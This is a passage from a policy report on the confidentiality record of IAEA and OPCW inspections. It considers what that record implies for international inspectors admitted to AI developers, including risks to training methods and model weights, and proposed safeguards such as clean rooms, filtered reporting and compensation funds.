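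Four leaked IAEA reports in a year and zero known losses of trade secrets therefore don't show that inspectors protect companies better than governments. Nearly all leaked reports become known (d is close to 100%), so four known leaks means about four leaks. If only 1% of trade secret losses become known (d = 1%), zero known losses could mean anything from none to about 300. Political information can also leak undetected if it goes to an intelligence service instead of a newspaper.

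### Data that would narrow the range

The simplest improvement would be a public log of incidents, perhaps attached to the OPCW's yearly report on confidentiality. The log could leave out the plant's name but record what kind of information was involved, whether it reached an outsider, who discovered the problem and how long that took. If outsiders discovered most incidents, that would suggest the agency's own detection was poor.

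An anonymous survey of inspected companies would help reveal losses they notice but do not report. The response rate would matter a great deal. *Missing data as data*, an article on what can be learned from gaps in data, gives the example of a burglary survey, in which zero reports mean much more if 99% of a town's people answered than if 10% did. Companies would probably answer more frankly if the survey organiser were independent of both the OPCW and their governments.

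Two separate searches could give an estimate of d. Suppose an audit of the agency's access records found 20 losses and the company survey found 10, with 5 on both lists. The audit would have found half of the losses in the survey, and if it found half of all losses, the total would be about 40. This estimate is valid only if the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, the real total is higher.

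Planted markers would reveal some of the leaks that owners never notice. The agency could give each recipient of a file a slightly different version, with a harmless change in wording or layout, so that a copy found elsewhere could be traced to its recipient. It could also place decoy files on its network that nobody has a reason to open. A company could not put false data in its declaration, which has to be accurate, but it could mark papers that have no bearing on compliance. Markers would still not detect an inspector who talks, or a rival who uses a document without showing it to anyone.

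Such a test could be small, because the bound depends on n multiplied by d. If a marker would expose half of all losses, 300 marked files with no sign of a loss would give a bound of 2%, compared with 6.3% for the 4,770 ordinary inspections at d = 1%.

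## What the record means for AI companies asked to admit inspectors

No treaty yet obliges AI developers to admit international inspectors, but researchers have drafted schemes that would, often modeled on the OPCW or the IAEA. The two agencies' record is much more reassuring about some kinds of developers' secrets than about others.

### One inspection, three kinds of information

Suppose a treaty obliges governments to declare every training run above a certain amount of computing. An international agency sends four inspectors to a developer to check the declaration for its newest model. After a week, they have found that the run used 20% more computing than the company declared. They also have a description of the training method, which they needed to judge whether the company's figures were plausible. To test the model's abilities, they have access to its weights, the learned numbers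 that make up the model and let anyone who copies them run it.

| What the inspectors obtain | Who else would want it | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Finding on compliance | Journalists, investors, rival governments | IAEA reports on Iran; the Douma documents |
| Description of the training method | Rival developers and the governments behind them | Process secrets at chemical and enrichment plants |
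| Access to the weights | Rival developers, foreign governments, criminals | None |

A finding that a famous AI developer had broken a treaty would probably leak. At least four IAEA reports on Iran reached the press on the day they were issued, and this news would be just as tempting. Investors could also profit from seeing it early. A finding that the developer had complied would be much less likely to leak, because few people would want to read it. The OPCW has inspected chemical plants thousands of times without any known leak of a routine report to the press.

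How much a leaked finding would hurt the company depends on what else is in the report. The IAEA reports how many centrifuges Iran has and the size of its uranium stock to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. An equally detailed AI report might give the number of chips, the length of the training run and the amount of data. A rival could use these to work out roughly what the model cost. If the report gave only how far the company had exceeded the limit, a leak would embarrass the company, but competitors would learn little about how it builds models.

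The record looks better for the training method, since no company is publicly known to have lost a process secret through an inspection. But a training method may be easier to exploit than a chemical process. A company that learns the temperature of a rival's reactor still needs a plant to use it, whereas a rival AI developer already has the chips and could try a new technique the same week. The technique may also be simple enough for an inspector to remember without notes.

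AI inspectors would also have more reason to pass on what they learn. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. Even the best-paid inspector could nearly quadruple their salary by taking a job at the bottom of the engineers' range. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years, after which they have to find other work. An AI inspector who moved to a rival company would save it some expensive experiments just by knowing which approach had worked elsewhere, even without stealing a document.

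Training methods, however, go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the OPCW's five-year secrecy agreement would outlast most methods. But investigators would have to work faster than the OPCW did. Its inquiry into the Douma leak took about seven months, long enough for a rival to train a model with a stolen method.

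The record contains no close precedent for a leak of model weights. Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of centrifuge designs is perhaps the nearest, but Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that people can copy and distribute weights without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material, but adds that the largest models can reach terabytes, which may make copying easier to detect. That depends on the speed of the connection, since a 2-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second and about six months at one megabit per second. A portable drive avoids the connection altogether, so inspectors would have to leave their devices outside.

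Even the most favourable figure for losses in the chemical industry is too high for model weights. If every loss had become public, the 3/n bound would be about one loss in 1,600 inspections. An agency that tested thirty models a month could stay within that bound and still lose one model's weights every four or five years. A company might tolerate that risk for a method but not for weights, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. Iran obtained IAEA reports and Russia tried to break into the OPCW's network for information about particular disputes. An agency that kept copies of several leading models at its headquarters would be a far more attractive target.

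### Two arguments about trusting inspectors

Someone who wanted AI companies to cooperate could argue from the chemical industry's experience.

1. *Inspectors have had many chances to take secrets.* The thousands of OPCW industry inspections bear this out, although samples were rare and many of the plants probably had little worth stealing.

2. *No company is known to have lost a secret this way.* This is true as far as outsiders can tell, though the OPCW does not describe the breaches it counts.

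3. *If inspectors often leaked secrets, some cases would have come out by now.* This is a good reason to doubt large-scale theft, but not to rule out scattered losses.

4. *AI inspections would resemble chemical ones.* This is the hardest premise to defend, because AI inspectors would have better-paid alternatives and might see secrets of much greater value.

The resemblance is closer for some kinds of visit than for others. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are optimistic about inspectors who walk through a data centre to check its hardware. Using only their senses, these inspectors would learn about the building's layout, its machines and how they are connected, which is what the agency sent them to check. An experienced chemical engineer can probably learn more from looking at a reactor and its pipes. The chemical industry's record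 is a reasonable guide for data centre visits of this kind.

An audit of a developer's safety practices would go much deeper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to see records of computing use, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. It acknowledges that this could expose valuable secrets to leaks, theft or sabotage, and proposes safeguards used in company mergers. Auditors would read sensitive files in "clean rooms" isolated from other systems, and would belong to "clean teams", whose members stay out of any decision where the information would give them a conflict of interest. Chemical inspectors have rarely needed this much access, so their record is weak evidence of how such audits would turn out.

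The opposite argument starts from the leaks and the hacking.

1. *Protected information from both agencies has repeatedly reached outsiders.* It has, but the known cases mostly involve politically important documents. Iran's more serious charge, that inspectors secretly supply its enemies, remains unproved.

2. *The agencies can rarely establish who was responsible.* This is right about the IAEA's quarterly reports, the Spiez laboratory's results and the Douma engineering assessment. It would matter to a company, which cannot sue a person it cannot identify.

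3. *An AI inspectorate would attract the same attackers.* It almost certainly would, and probably more of them.

4. *An AI inspectorate would protect its information no better.* This does not follow from the record. The IAEA loses control of its reports on Iran because it sends them to officials in every member state, and a new agency could circulate much less.

Another problem with the second argument is that a company that refuses inspectors can still lose secrets through its own staff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, reported that in October 2026 OpenAI parted with two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly told an outside group that tests AI models how its systems are built. Two weeks later DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that an alleged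 attempt to make recordings at the company had led researchers to call for tighter controls on what employees can see. If 1,000 employees know a training method, four inspectors add 0.4% to the number of people who could leak it. The risk would rise by more than that if one of the inspectors worked for a foreign intelligence service, as some members of the UN teams in Iraq apparently did.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about what inspectors see during a visit and the second is mostly about what agencies write down, store and send to governments. A developer could accept much of both and conclude that it should let inspectors see what they need but take very little away with them.

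### What the AI proposals assume about secrecy

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the IAEA's duty to "take every precaution" to protect secrets and adds that its staff "face criminal penalties for leaks". The record does not support the claim about penalties, because IAEA staff normally have immunity for their official acts and none of the known cases includes the prosecution of an inspector.

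The draft treaty would also give much information to the two governments with the most use for it. Its technical body must pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China and "not filter or withhold information." Inspectors who visit a suspected site may report only what is pertinent to the agreement. But the treaty would restrict research into better training methods, so a description of a company's method could easily be pertinent. The draft protects model weights better, since no state would gain access to a model it had not trained unless the owner agreed.

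Leaks to the press might be rarer than they are at the IAEA, because only two governments would receive the full file. But an American company would mainly fear China learning its methods, which the treaty would allow without any breach. The draft also suggests that the two governments could supply auditors to work inside selected organisations. The UN commission in Iraq relied on lent staff in a similar way, which made it easy to exploit. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks and accept them because they consider the race to superintelligence far more dangerous. A company that does not share this view has less reason to accept the leaks.

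Krawec (2026) suggests in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that developers could submit private lists of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in each data centre. She expects them to be more willing to do so if the lists are as confidential as states' declarations to the IAEA. The known leaks from the IAEA mostly involve its reports on Iran, not the declarations behind them. But those reports repeat many of the declared figures, and an AI agency that published chip counts in its findings would reveal information the lists were meant to keep private.

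*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the chemical weapons treaty and the OPCW as one of the strongest examples of a global ban. That may be fair for chemical disarmament, but the OPCW's record on confidentiality is weaker, by its own breach counts.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose a new AI agency modelled on the OPCW, based on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. They found that treaty organisations' own inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to check on each other. The agency would therefore rely mainly on continuous data about electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, with visits as a second layer. Inspectors would learn fewer secrets because they would make fewer visits, but the agency would hold a large store of data that hackers could steal. Daley (*Proving the Negative*,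 2026) warns that even a series of totals could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that an adversary could analyse stored data years later with better AI.

Inspectors could also learn secrets through interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors ask researchers whether they have done forbidden work, and cites the right of chemical inspectors to interview plant staff. A chemical company can cover the label on a drum, but a researcher would find it harder to show that they have not worked on a banned technique without describing their actual work.

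Harack and colleagues deal with this problem most directly. They note that an agency can wipe a computer's memory but not a person's. They propose that both sides inspect and guard a data centre in a neutral country. The company's files would stay inside, and most of the checking would be automatic. If the software could not settle a question, a human assessor could study part of the material and send out a single bit for each judgement, indicating whether the company had complied. A hundred judgements would take up less than 13 bytes, so the official channel could not carry a training method, let alone weights.

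Assessors would still remember what they saw after they left. Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for any state or leading AI company for some years, or in extreme cases having them live in isolation, though they expect isolation to be unworkable in most situations. Even a job ban would make recruitment harder for an agency that already paid far less than industry. The controlled rooms have some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine sensitive source code in such rooms.

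Replacing human assessors with software would avoid the problem that people remember what they see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an AI system that would analyze sensitive data and release only a non-sensitive result. However, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cautions that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced governments. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a company had complied without revealing anything else, but the methods reviewed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) do not hide a model's architecture, which developers often guard closely.

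Daley says such schemes need "filterability". An agency should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the company should be able to check what the agency collected, kept and disclosed. He writes that "'trust the inspector' is not a security architecture." He concedes that nobody yet knows whether filterability is possible for advanced AI computing when the adversary is a state. The OPCW's filtered sampling software and the host's check of outgoing papers are modest versions of the idea.

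### What companies and governments have accepted so far

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said they would welcome third-party evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for this access in response. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led body similar to the one that regulates American stockbrokers.

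Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because findings could reveal trade secrets. Chemical companies can also check for secrets, but they cannot make OPCW inspectors remove information relevant to compliance. If an AI developer could also remove unwelcome conclusions, its evaluators would no longer be doing what inspectors do.

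None of these offers amounts to accepting inspectors from an international agency, and governments might not allow companies to accept them. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked both companies not to share their new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute had typically tested models before release. If the United States makes a close ally wait, it would presumably be much more reluctant to admit a team that included Chinese inspectors.

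The European Union has gone furthest in writing secrecy duties into law. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. It exempts cases covered by the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage, adds national security and classified information to the list.

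These duties have mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models came into force. The act allows the Commission to request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. But Article 78 requires authorities to request only what is strictly necessary and to delete data they no longer need. A similar rule might have prevented the 2012 theft from an old IAEA server.

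The act also keeps some information out of the system altogether by exempting police forces' sensitive operational data from the monitoring that makers of high-risk AI systems must carry out after sale (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER IX*).

Strong secrecy rules can hinder enforcement. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 sets too high a bar for regulators, because the act does not define "strictly necessary" and a company can often obstruct access just by claiming a trade secret. The article does say that confidentiality must not prevent effective enforcement. Much will depend on whether the Commission can make a company justify its claims or, as at chemical plants, offer another way to resolve the concern.

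Less is public about the terms on which government institutes handle companies' secrets. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations asked the White House in September 2026 to release its voluntary AI security framework. Two months later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the officials pass on what the centre learned from testing a model, people outside the centre will have the company's information without a leak.

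There appears to be no public report of the Commission or either government's testers breaching a developer's secrets. This is weak evidence of good security. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, and even if every loss came to light, 50 tests without one, for example, would still leave a 3/n upper bound of 6% on the loss rate per test. In the OpenAI case, the information went from the company's staff to the testers, and the public accounts do not accuse the testers of passing it on.

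### Safeguards and what they would cost

Every safeguard against leaks makes verification harder in some way. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and the doubts lead others to demand more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An AI agency could fail in the same way if it protected secrets so well that nobody believed its findings.

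Many people can read the reports on the IAEA's website for member states, and the simplest lesson is to send reports to fewer people. An AI agency could send every member a short verdict and let only a small panel see the evidence. Having fewer readers would also make a leak easier to trace, although the Parchin draft leaked despite a much smaller circulation. But most governments would have to trust the panel without seeing the evidence, and a state accused of secret AI training would ask to see it, as Syria did over Douma.

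A new agency could also keep less at headquarters, where a foreign intelligence service can steal a whole archive at once. Inspectors could leave the description of the training method in a sealed store at the company and take away only the file's hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The agency could later prove that the company had tampered with the file, but it could not recover the original. It would also have to return to the site to reopen an old case. Iran has shut inspectors out of its bombed plants since June 2025, and an agency in that position would lose access to its own evidence. Weights should not leave the developer's premises, so the agency would have to test models on equipment it did not fully control.

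The tribunal overturned Brendan Whelan's punishment because the OPCW had denied him due process, which is a reason to design the breach procedure before the first leak. Investigators should tell the accused the charge in writing, and tell them again if it changes. Investigators should not work for the head of the agency, whose reputation is at stake. A company should also be able to start an inquiry, which it cannot do at the OPCW. However, companies or governments could use complaints to remove inspectors who were too good at their jobs. The agency would need trained substitutes, who would be scarce and expensive.

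Inspectors who disagree with a finding need a way to object without going to the press. An AI agency could set up a small panel of outsiders with security clearance to hear them. The OPCW's dissenters had no such panel. The draft MIRI treaty protects people who report violations, hidden chips or false declarations, but it does not clearly cover an inspector who thinks the agency's own finding is wrong. A hearing before the panel would take time, which is awkward under a treaty that gives an accused state five days to reply to concerns. If the disagreement leaked, the accused state would use it, as Syria and Russia did after Douma.

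Companies could judge an agency more easily if it published its incidents, including what kind of information was involved and whether it reached an outsider. The OPCW gives only totals. But there are only a few leading AI developers, compared with thousands of chemical plants, so even an anonymous entry about stolen weights might identify the company. The agency's staff might also avoid copying evidence they needed for fear of adding to the count. The agency could start with trial inspections of data centres, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes as a step towards a full inspection system. Including marked but worthless files among the papers would provide some evidence about leaks before anything valuable was at risk.

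Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, an AI treaty could create a compensation fund for lost secrets, and it could borrow the American rule that shifts the burden of proof to the government. Member states would have to pay for the fund, and an agency worried about large claims might tell its inspectors to look at less. Some companies would also blame an inspection when a rival had discovered their method independently. The fund could cover a lost training method, whose value falls within a couple of years. Compensation would be less adequate for stolen weights, because the damage may fall on people outside the company and no payment would stop the thief from running the model.
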